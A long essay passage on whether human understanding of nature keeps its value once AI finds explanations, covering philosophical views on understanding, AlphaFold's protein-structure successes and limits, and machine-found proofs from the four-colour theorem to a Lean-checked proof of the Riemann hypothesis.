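Heidari and Mohseni answer that understanding serves human ends only when people hold it. This is reasonable as a point about the uses of understanding. But if understanding is also valuable in itself, they need to explain why it would stop being valuable when a machine has it. In a footnote, they decline to consider whether science should also serve the purposes of AI systems, if those systems ever have any. Without an answer to that question, it is hard to say whether the value of understanding would be lost or would remain in the machines.

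They could avoid the problem by saying that understanding is good *for* the person who has it, as health is. If one person falls ill while a stranger recovers, the world may contain as much health as before, but the first person is still worse off. Similarly, people who stopped understanding nature would have lost something even if a machine had gained it. But if what matters is that the universe contains minds that understand it deeply, then a superintelligence might understand it better than every physicist who has ever lived, and the world could be better than it is now.

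Another difficulty with treating understanding as something like health is that very few people understand subjects such as quantum mechanics. If understanding benefits only those who have it, most people would lose nothing but the subject's uses if physicists forgot it tomorrow. Heidari and Mohseni want to count a physicist's understanding as part of everyone's, because other people can question physicists and learn from them. People could also learn from a superintelligence that could teach its discoveries, but not from one that knew things no human could ever learn. This suggests that what matters is whether people could come to share an understanding, not who has it first.

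A superintelligence might also not understand anything. It would presumably pass the usual tests of understanding, such as explaining a result and predicting what would happen if conditions changed. Zagzebski, however, considers understanding a state of "conscious transparency", in which people are directly aware of what they understand. If she is right, a machine without consciousness would understand nothing, and the value of understanding would be lost rather than transferred to the machine. Critics reply that understanding is often far less transparent, since people who explained illness by black bile also felt that they understood it. This is a good objection to the idea that people can always tell when they understand, but it doesn't settle whether understanding requires consciousness or whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

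### Grasping an explanation and finding it

Whiting also has an objection to Pritchard that would apply even if understanding always required an achievement. Climbing Mount Everest is an achievement, but it doesn't follow that sitting on the summit is one, even if climbing is the only way to get there. The achievement of gaining understanding may therefore explain why it is good to *come* to understand something, but not why it is good to go on understanding it. Whiting gives the example of graduating from a top university with a first-class degree, which is an achievement. Being a graduate is also valuable, but for different reasons, such as a better career.

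Zagzebski offers a way to resist this. She thinks that how people acquire knowledge can be part of the state of knowing. A mathematician who spent ten years finding a proof might value her understanding of it differently from one who read it in an afternoon, much as people value Diana's dress differently from the replica. Whiting admits that his objection isn't decisive. But if both mathematicians can explain, apply and extend the proof, they understand it equally well, and the years of work seem to be part of how one of them came to understand it, not part of the understanding itself.

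This distinction matters for the teaching view. A person who reached the summit of Everest by helicopter would see what the climbers see without having climbed. Similarly, a superintelligence that taught well could give people an excellent grasp of an explanation that none of them had discovered. If the main value lies in grasping the explanation, as Ross's comparison suggests, good teaching could preserve most of it, but if it lies in the discovery, even perfect teaching would preserve very little.

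People can find an explanation for themselves without being the first to find it. A child with a handful of counters can still discover that adding the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square, thousands of years after someone first noticed it. An AI tutor could give hints and withhold the answer, so people could keep making such discoveries indefinitely. But they could rarely be the first, unless the superintelligence had overlooked something or deliberately left it for them.

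Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the extreme case, a "solved world" in which machines do everything useful better than people can. Work would lose its point, and so would the many leisure activities that have a practical purpose. Even studying could become unnecessary if technology could put knowledge directly into people's brains. Bostrom suggests, among other things, that people could adopt artificial purposes, as they do in games. A golfer wants the ball to go into the hole but would not be satisfied with carrying it there by hand. Similarly, scientists in a solved world could agree to look for an explanation without asking the machines for it.

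Many scientists would find this a poor substitute, because they want to discover things that other people need, and no one needs a scientist to find an explanation that a machine could supply in a second. But Pritchard tests the value of achievement by asking people to ignore practical advantages and disadvantages, which have almost disappeared in Bostrom's world. If Pritchard is right that people should still prefer the achievement, a scientist who finds an explanation without help in that world has done something as valuable in itself as a scientist who finds one today. The scientist would lose the chance to contribute something that others lack. Many researchers may care about this most, but it is a different good from understanding, and most people have never had that chance.

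## What AlphaFold explained and what it left unexplained

Since 2020, biologists have used AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than they can. It is probably the best case so far in the natural sciences for studying how much people can learn from a system whose results they trust but whose workings they can't follow.

### Three questions about folding

Proteins perform many of the tasks in living cells, such as carrying oxygen and copying DNA. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. In water, the chain usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. In 1961, Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues reported that an enzyme they had unfolded could refold in a test tube. The rest of the cell was absent, so the sequence of amino acids must have been enough to determine the shape.

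A chain can't find its shape by trying every possibility. Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano (2025), in *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, repeat a famous calculation by Cyrus Levinthal, who estimated that even a small protein of 100 amino acids has at least 3²⁰⁰ possible shapes. If the chain tried a new one every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, the search would take:

```
3²⁰⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds ≈ 3 × 10⁸⁰ seconds ≈ 10⁷³ years
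```

The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, and many proteins fold in less than a second. Something must guide the chain.

In *The protein-folding problem, 50 years on* (2012), Ken Dill and Justin MacCallum divided the folding problem into three questions:

1. Which structure does a given sequence take, and can a computer predict it?
2. What forces determine that structure?
3. By what path does the chain get there so fast?

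A scientist can answer the first question without answering the other two, just as someone could know where every river reaches the sea without knowing why water runs downhill or what course each river takes.

### How AlphaFold 2 gets from a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold 2 was the breakthrough. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. The program first searches databases for sequences similar to that of the protein it is predicting, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that matching positions fall in the same column.

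These related sequences contain clues about shape. Suppose that two amino acids are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein, and that they attract each other because one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. If a mutation reverses one of the charges, the protein may work badly until a second mutation reverses the other. In this invented example, K is a positively charged amino acid and E a negatively charged one:

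```
             position 12    position 80
species A         K              E
species B         K              E
species C         E              K
species D         E              K
```

When two positions in a protein change together over evolution, it suggests that they are close in space. Biologists call this pattern of change coevolution, and they used it to predict structures before AlphaFold.

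AlphaFold 2 then passes two tables through a neural network. One table holds the aligned sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of positions in the chain and represents how the two are related in space. The main part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks, and in each block the two tables update each other. The network also processes the pairs in triangles, because distances have to be consistent. If one amino acid is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 6 ångströms from a third, then the first and third can't be more than 11 ångströms apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

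The last part of the network turns the tables into a three-dimensional structure. It treats the amino acids as separate rigid pieces that all start at the same point, then moves and turns them until they form a folded chain. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurate that part of the predicted structure is. On 10,795 protein chains that were newer than its training data, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the confidence score and the true accuracy. A biologist can therefore see which parts of a prediction to doubt. Accuracy falls sharply when the program can find fewer than about 30 related sequences.

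The designers built some geometry into the network but wrote no rules for how proteins fold. The network learned from structures that other scientists had determined by experiment. It learned, for instance, to form hydrogen bonds, weak attractions that help hold proteins together, even though the designers gave it no score for them.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

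Experimenters took about sixty years to determine some 200,000 protein structures. The public AlphaFold database now has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

Most later systems predict how proteins combine with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, covers DNA, RNA, ions and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Like many of its rivals, it is a diffusion model, which generates a structure by starting from random positions and removing the noise step by step. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the small molecule correctly in 80.5 per cent of cases on a standard test, and in 93.2 per cent when researchers specified which pocket of the protein to use. Boltz-2, released in 2025, also predicts how tightly a drug will bind. Other programs, such as Meta's ESMFold and Apple's SimpleFold,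 do not use the aligned sequences.

### The argument over what AlphaFold solved

When the CASP14 organisers announced that DeepMind had solved the protein-folding problem, biologists began to argue about which problem they meant. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* argues that the basic task of predicting a structure from a sequence is solved, at least for most proteins that fold and as long as the program has its databases. It dismisses as "semantics" the objection that a solution implies understanding. But it considers the wider problem unsolved, including how a protein reaches its structure and how it changes shape when it meets other molecules.

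Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) take the opposite view of understanding in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*. They compare AlphaFold's predictions to skipping to the last scene of a film, which reveals how the story ends but not why. In their view, a solution to the folding problem would derive a protein's structure from physics and chemistry. They regard AlphaFold as a step towards that, much as Mendeleev's periodic table organised the elements decades before quantum mechanics explained the pattern.

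Balasco and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AlphaFold comes close to answering only the first of the three questions. *AI and the problems of protein folding*, a post on the physics blog Soft Machines, says that AlphaFold has "definitively solved" structure prediction but counts at least three other folding problems, including why proteins misfold in diseases such as Alzheimer's. By 2026, according to *Determinants of Protein Folding Pathways*, researchers were turning their attention to how proteins fold.

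These scientists agree on nearly all the facts. They accept that AlphaFold predicts most structures well, and none of them thinks it has revealed the path a protein takes as it folds. They disagree mainly about the word "solved", which was also in dispute when De Toffoli and Duede denied that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But the disagreement isn't only about words, because a program that had captured the forces behind folding should also give the right answer when someone changes the protein or its surroundings. Biologists have tested whether AlphaFold does this.

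### Changing the protein

Balasco and colleagues tested AlphaFold on Gbeta1, a small protein in which earlier experimenters had studied the effect of changing each amino acid. Some single changes were so damaging that the experimenters could not produce the protein. Balasco and colleagues put up to eight of these changes into the sequence at once, and AlphaFold still predicted the normal structure.

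They think this blindness has contributed to AlphaFold's success. Haemoglobin, for example, consists of four chains that support each other, each with an iron-containing group called haem. Given a single chain and no haem, AlphaFold predicts the shape the chain has inside the complete molecule. Biologists usually want to know that shape, even if the chain would not be stable alone. AlphaFold learned from proteins that had folded, so its predictions are better read as the shape a protein will have if it folds than as evidence that it will fold.

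In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran a similar test on AlphaFold 3 and three other programs that predict how small molecules attach to proteins. They altered the pocket where a molecule binds. In one version they replaced the amino acids around the pocket with glycine, which has almost nothing to hold the molecule in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The programs often still put the molecule in its old position. In the University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, Lill proposes building physical and chemical laws into future models.

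These alterations are extreme, and a drug designer would rarely want to know about a protein whose binding site has been destroyed. But the weakness also shows up on ordinary proteins. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that, by every measure of success it used, the accuracy of such programs depended strongly on how closely a new case resembled their training data.

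### Proteins with two shapes

A few proteins switch between two folded structures. One is RfaH, which helps bacteria control their genes. One end is normally a bundle of spirals, but it refolds into a flat sheet when the protein attaches to the machinery that copies genes into RNA. If AlphaFold learned the forces that act on a protein chain, it should be able to predict both structures.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested whether AlphaFold could predict both structures of 92 fold-switching proteins. They generated more than 280,000 predictions using AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and two techniques for producing alternative structures. The predictions included both structures for only 32 of the 92 proteins (35 per cent), although most of these structures had probably been in the training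 data. They then made roughly another 280,000 predictions for seven other proteins whose second structure was not in the training data, and found that structure for only one of them.

The confidence scores did not help identify the predictions that matched a known structure. With the more successful of the two coaxing techniques, about 30 per cent of all predictions matched neither known structure, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the predictions with the highest confidence.

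Chakravarty and colleagues suspected that some of the successes came from memorization, so they gave a version of AlphaFold 2 the sequence for just the switching end of RfaH. They supplied no related sequences and allowed only one pass through the network. All 25 predictions were the bundle of spirals, but in experiments that piece of the protein folds into the flat sheet when it is alone. The program seemed to have associated the sequence with a structure from its training data, without inferring how the piece folds on its own.

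Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed the better technique for getting AlphaFold 2 to predict a second structure, disagree. They argue that the program can infer that structure from coevolution if it receives one small group of closely related sequences at a time. When they scrambled the sequences so that positions no longer changed together, the program found the known structures less often.

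In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) replied by testing CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers had trained without any alternative structures. They gave CFold the 12 groups of sequences that Wayment-Steele and colleagues had relied on and made 1,200 predictions, none of which matched experiment. CFold may be a weaker program, but it found the main structures of several fold-switching proteins when given the full set of related sequences. In a broader test, where most of the alternative structures involved smaller changes of shape, it predicted 57 per cent of them. So the network can predict some structures it has not memorised, but apparently not those that require a complete refolding.

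Lauren Porter helped run both the original test and the reply, so these results are not independent. Fold switchers are also rare, at perhaps 4 or 5 per cent of proteins. They are still a useful test, because a program that has memorised the usual answer will appear to model the physics except where that answer is wrong.

### Something like an energy function

Some evidence also suggests that AlphaFold learned more than a catalogue of shapes. A folded protein normally settles into a state of low energy. An energy function gives each possible shape a number, and the best shape for a sequence has the lowest number. If AlphaFold learned such a function, it should be able to tell good structures from bad ones even without the sequences of related proteins.

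Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) tested this in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. They used 133 proteins with known structures and thousands of decoys for each, which were candidate structures ranging from nearly right to badly wrong. They gave AlphaFold a sequence and a decoy, with no related sequences, and ranked the decoys by a score based on its confidence and on how little it changed them. The average correlation between this ranking and the true quality of the decoys was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for a specialised neural network and 0.760 for the energy function of Rosetta, a leading hand-designed program.

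However, AlphaFold predicted the same proteins poorly when it had neither related sequences nor a decoy to start from. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggest that coevolution gets the program close to the right structure, and that the energy function it has learned then guides it the rest of the way. By "energy" they mean a score that is best near the real structure, not the physical quantity.

Chakravarty and colleagues used the same method to predict which of a fold switcher's two structures was more stable. The predictions were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. AlphaFold is apparently much better at recognising a plausible protein than at comparing two plausible structures of the same protein.

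This fits the conclusion of *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* that AlphaFold has probably learned an energy function, but one that resembles nature's only near the bottoms of the valleys. The paper found that AlphaFold's scores for whether proteins would bind to a protein called LC8 matched the measured strength of binding. An energy function like this would explain why the program can refine a nearly correct structure yet miss the effects of a severely damaging mutation. It would only partly answer the question about forces, and biologists still couldn't read it inside the network.

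The question about the path has a clearer answer. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) studied 170 proteins whose folding had already been measured in experiments. Some fold in a single step, while others pass through an intermediate stage. The researchers tested whether the series of structures that each prediction program produces on the way to its final answer could be used to tell the two groups apart. AlphaFold 2's series gave the right answer about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A rule that used only chain length was right about 66 per cent of the time.

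The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaFold, since its designers never meant the stages of its calculation to represent moments in time. Still, biologists now know that they can't learn how a protein folds by watching AlphaFold predict it, which would have been a remarkable shortcut.

### Reading concepts out of the network

If AlphaFold contains knowledge that biologists lack, they might be able to extract it. Jumper and colleagues made a start by training extra components to show the network's predicted structure after each block, which gave 192 intermediate structures for every protein. For one bacterial protein, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the parts for many blocks before it reached a good structure.

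Another approach is to study a network while it learns. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* describes how the OpenFold team examined the predictions of OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, at successive stages of training. The network first learned to spread a protein out along a line, then in a plane, and later in three dimensions.

Elana Simon and James Zou went further in *InterPLM* (2024), which examines ESM-2, the language model behind ESMFold. ESM-2 learned by filling in missing amino acids in protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Simon and Zou used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first one's activity into a larger number of simpler features, few of which are active at once. In a single layer, they found up to 2,548 features that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites and common structural patterns,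 compared with at most 46 individual neurons.

This is progress against epistemic opacity because it describes part of the network in terms that biologists use. But Simon and Zou identified these features by comparing them with existing databases, so a match shows that the model has picked up something people already knew. They also found consistent features that matched nothing in the databases. Biologists might learn something new from these, but someone has to work out what each one means and check it against real proteins.

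### How a prediction helped to explain fertilisation

Biologists have learned more from AlphaFold's predictions than from studying the network that makes them. One example is fertilisation, which requires proteins on the sperm and egg to bind to each other. Biologists knew several of the proteins that vertebrates need for this, including Izumo1 and Spaca6 on the sperm, but not how they worked together. *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (Deneke, Blaha et al., 2024) searched for possible partners using a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins combine. AlphaFold predicted that Izumo1 and Spaca6 form a complex with a third protein, Tmem81.

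To test the idea, the researchers disabled the gene for Tmem81 in zebrafish and mice, and the males became infertile. They found evidence that the three proteins bind to each other in zebrafish sperm. They also found that the three together form the site where a zebrafish egg protein called Bouncer attaches. Mammals have a different egg protein, Juno, but appear to use the same three sperm proteins.

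Biologists can now explain why removing Tmem81 makes a male infertile, and predict that a mutation that stops the three proteins from fitting together should have the same effect. This counts as understanding by any of the usual tests, even though nobody can say exactly how the network produced its prediction.

Researchers also use AlphaFold's structures to study the path a protein takes as it folds. The program *FoldPAthreader* searches the AlphaFold database for a protein's distant relatives and uses them to predict the order in which its parts fold. Its results suggest that the parts evolution has changed least tend to form first. AlphaFold did not answer the question of folding order, but its database provided far more structures to search.

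### Whether an opaque model can give people understanding

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists can learn from a model without knowing every detail of how it works, as long as they have evidence connecting it to the thing they want to understand. Similarly, a programmer can use a function that multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to *n* without knowing which of several methods it uses. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting the model to its subject "link uncertainty", and considers it a greater obstacle to understanding than the model's opacity.

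She compares two opaque neural networks that classify photographs, only one of which has a well-supported link to its subject. The first identifies skin cancer, and doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. The second was supposed to detect people's sexual orientation from their faces, and its makers suggested that it supported a theory about hormones before birth. There was little evidence that it was responding to the effects of those hormones rather than to grooming or how people photograph themselves.

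The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. They argue that if understanding requires an explanation of why something happens, then people's poor grasp of a neural network does limit what they can understand with it.

AlphaFold supports parts of both positions. Sullivan's link is strong for the question of which structure a sequence takes. Anfinsen's experiment showed that the sequence determines the structure, biologists know why coevolution reveals which amino acids touch, and CASP tested the predictions blind. But that strength does not carry over to other questions. The Gbeta1 and RfaH results show that the same network can predict a protein's usual shape very well and still be bad at predicting what would happen if someone changed the protein. Answering such questions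 is a large part of understanding, so Räz and Beisbart seem to be right about the forces and the path.

Duede, who doubted that a record of accuracy is enough to show that a neural network is reliable, is more hopeful about its role in discovery. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), he distinguishes between using a network's output to justify a claim and using it to find a claim worth testing. In one of his examples, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow large earthquakes. The researchers looked for physical quantities that matched its predictions and found some that the standard theory had neglected. They could then investigate those quantities with the usual methods of geophysics, and the network's opacity no longer mattered because the final argument didn't depend on trusting it.

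The fertilisation research fits Duede's account closely. The idea that Tmem81 belonged with the other two proteins came from AlphaFold, and much of the evidence came from infertile fish and mice. His account applies less well to the 200 million structures in the database, most of which will never be tested experimentally. A biologist who relies on an untested structure is using AlphaFold's output as the justification.

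AlphaFold is also a narrow tool, and people could keep using tools like it without ever building superintelligence. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that people normally give a predictive model its problem, its training data and its measure of success. Nobody can ask AlphaFold why three proteins should fit together. Deneke, Blaha and colleagues had to decide that fertilisation was worth studying, design the experiments and interpret the results, and by the time they had finished they understood what they had found. A superintelligence could do all of that work itself, and people would then have to learn about Tmem81 in some other way.

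## Machine-found proofs, from the four-colour theorem to the Riemann hypothesis

Biologists could test AlphaFold's prediction about Tmem81 in fish and mice, but mathematicians have no such experiments to run on a finished proof. If a machine finds the proof and a program checks it, they can know the theorem is true without learning anything else. They first had to judge such a result in 1976, with the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem.

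### The proof that nobody could survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four-colour theorem using about 1,200 hours of computer time. Their proof starts by assuming that some map needs five colours. If the smallest such map had a region with only three neighbours, merging that region into one of them would give a smaller map, which could be coloured with four colours. When the region is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so the fourth is free and the original map doesn't need five. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain such a region. Mathematicians call an arrangement that they can rule out in this way reducible.

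Every map has a region with five neighbours or fewer, so ruling out each of those cases would prove the four-colour theorem. Alfred Kempe thought he had done so in 1879, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of well over a thousand larger arrangements. They argued, largely by hand, that any smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that every arrangement was reducible, meaning that no such map could contain it.

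In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it from beginning to end and be convinced. Nobody could do this with the computer's part. People who accepted the theorem were relying on evidence that computers are reliable, the kind of evidence physicists use and mathematicians were not supposed to need.

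Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about mathematicians on Mars. They admire a genius called Simon, whose proofs they can check at first. Later Simon's arguments become too long for them to check, and "Simon says" becomes an acceptable step in a Martian proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, and that the difference is in how strong the evidence is for trusting the computer. Simon is also much like a superintelligence whose results people accept on its word.

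Most mathematicians accepted the four-colour theorem anyway, and they had better reasons than the Martians did. They understood the strategy, knew what the program was looking for, and could write their own program to repeat the search. Some of the lingering doubts were about the part Appel and Haken had done by hand. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof in the 1990s, with 633 arrangements, they remarked that as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all the original handwork. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005, using a proof checker called Coq.

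So people understood much of the proof. They could explain why the theorem would follow if every arrangement on the list was reducible, but they could give no reason why every arrangement was reducible except that the computer had checked them all.

### What a Lean check establishes

A proof checker such as Lean removes most of Tymoczko's worry about reliability. The author writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. Other people can write their own kernels and run them on the same proof. Few human proofs could pass such a test as written. De Toffoli and Duede, who deny that unintelligible AI proofs are real solutions, concede that mathematicians' own proofs are often incomplete, depend on unstated assumptions and contain small mistakes.

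But a kernel only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. Suppose an author wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and writes "two odd numbers" by mistake. Lean will accept a proof, because the new statement is trivially true. Someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what people think it means.

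A Lean proof also may not vouch for the written paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They wanted to show that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a deliberately wrong argument, which factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to turn that argument into Lean. The factorisation can't be right, because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 and *p*(0) is 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem was true and Lean had confirmed it, but the argument that the user had written was still wrong.

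In October 2026 they reported that something similar had happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI had published a paper with a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function's transform, up to a given order, using derivatives of the original function up to four orders higher. The closest theorem in the Lean proof needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. The paper and the Lean proof also reach different bounds on the effect of pressure, by substantially different arguments.

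Bastounis and colleagues say they haven't shown the written proof to be wrong. The extra derivative evidently didn't affect the theorem, since the Lean proof still reaches the theorem's conclusion with the weaker lemma. They also prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is harder than any problem a computer can solve, but this result covers every possible ambiguous text, and a competent person may still translate a particular paper correctly.

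Their finding matters more for understanding the result than for knowing whether it is true. Anyone who wants to know why the Navier–Stokes equations can break down will read the paper, because it is the version written for people. The argument they learn will differ in places from the one the computer checked, so they will need the old methods, such as refereeing, to find out whether it is sound.

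### The October release

Also in October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 papers in one day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), OpenAI's results are mostly unintelligible to people, and just under half came with Lean proofs. For the rest, someone has to follow the argument just to find out whether it is right.

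Neal McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and checked that they were internally consistent. He adds, in *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026), "not that I understood any of them". When the four-colour theorem was proved, checking a computer's work still required someone to know what the computer was supposed to do.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is the sum

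ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number *s* except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that the real part of *s* is exactly ½ at every other zero. The zeros matter because they determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing.

Almost nobody thought the hypothesis was false. Pagel notes that computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases, and that mathematicians had spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". A proof turns all those results into theorems, a large gain for anyone who cares mainly about results. But mathematicians hoped to learn most from the reasons the hypothesis is true.

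On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covered a generalisation of the hypothesis to a wider family of functions. He published a four-page announcement and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper explaining the argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. In July Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean at Imperial College London, had said that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof.

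Alpöge had guided Claude for months, but by his own account it "far outpaced" him towards the end. He admitted that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics and was presenting a complete argument before he understood everything around it.

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI produces. The day after it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

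1. **Is the formal statement correct?** It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched.
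4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

The communities had "full confidence" in the proof and looked forward to explaining its ideas. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) that one checker verified the entire exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds.

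A person would need rather longer. Alpöge at first gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages, and said that it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted a few days later that this number was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, with no days off, reading it would take:

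```
60,000 pages ÷ 20 pages a day = 3,000 days ≈ 8.2 years
```

Twenty pages a day is fast for mathematics. A careful reader might manage 10 pages per working day, and at that rate the proof would take 24 years to read, more than half a career. McBurnett quotes Buzzard from *The Register*: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Two weeks of digestion

Nobody had to spend eight years on this argument. Alpöge had said he expected simplifications to come quickly and planned to understand the argument himself, give talks about it and write it up properly, but other people started before he had the chance.

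On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new version of the Lean proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports that it came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than Alpöge's original and proves the same theorems. By the next day it had passed all of Rubinstein's checks. The original's length was therefore a poor guide to how difficult the proof had to be, and Alpöge had already guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one because cutting a proof past a certain point makes it harder to follow.

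Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, had by then written a guide to the proof for people who know classical number theory. He drafted it with Claude and two other AI systems. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. McBurnett lists several other projects, including a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps taken on trust. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

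This work has made the outline of the argument fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well. The estimate concerns certain totals over the prime numbers up to *x*. A zero of the zeta function with real part β greater than ½ would add a wave to such a total, with a height that grows like *x* to the power β. The proof shows that, throughout certain long stretches of numbers, the totals stay within a limit that grows only slightly faster than the square root of *x*. These stretches occur arbitrarily far out.

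Suppose that β were 0.6. Leaving out constant factors, the ceiling and the wave would compare like this:

| *x* | Ceiling, about *x*^0.5 | Wave, about *x*^0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| one million | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| one trillion | 1,000,000 | 16,000,000 |

The wave would eventually exceed the ceiling, so no such zero can exist. The relevant zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½. If none lies to the right of the line, none lies to the left either, so they all lie on it.

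A student could learn this much in an afternoon and would understand something true about the proof, but would have no idea why the ceiling holds. According to the atlas, that part of the proof relies on chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. The number of lifts in a chain is about the square root of *x*, so when *x* is a million there are about a thousand.

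The guides for human readers mostly stop at this point. Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which he reduces to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation from an average over primes but states that it does not derive the arithmetic bound the argument still needs. Buzzard's remark is therefore a little out of date, because people can now say what the theorem follows from and have narrowed what they don't understand to one estimate.

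Mathematicians can also test their understanding of a method by applying it elsewhere. McBurnett reports that within ten days a company called Axiom had extended the proof to a further version of the hypothesis, for families of number systems, although the extension's Lean code assumes three published theorems. The extension shows that the method works beyond the original problem. It is weaker evidence that people understand the method, because much of the work in these weeks came from people using AI, and someone can direct an AI to extend an argument without understanding it.

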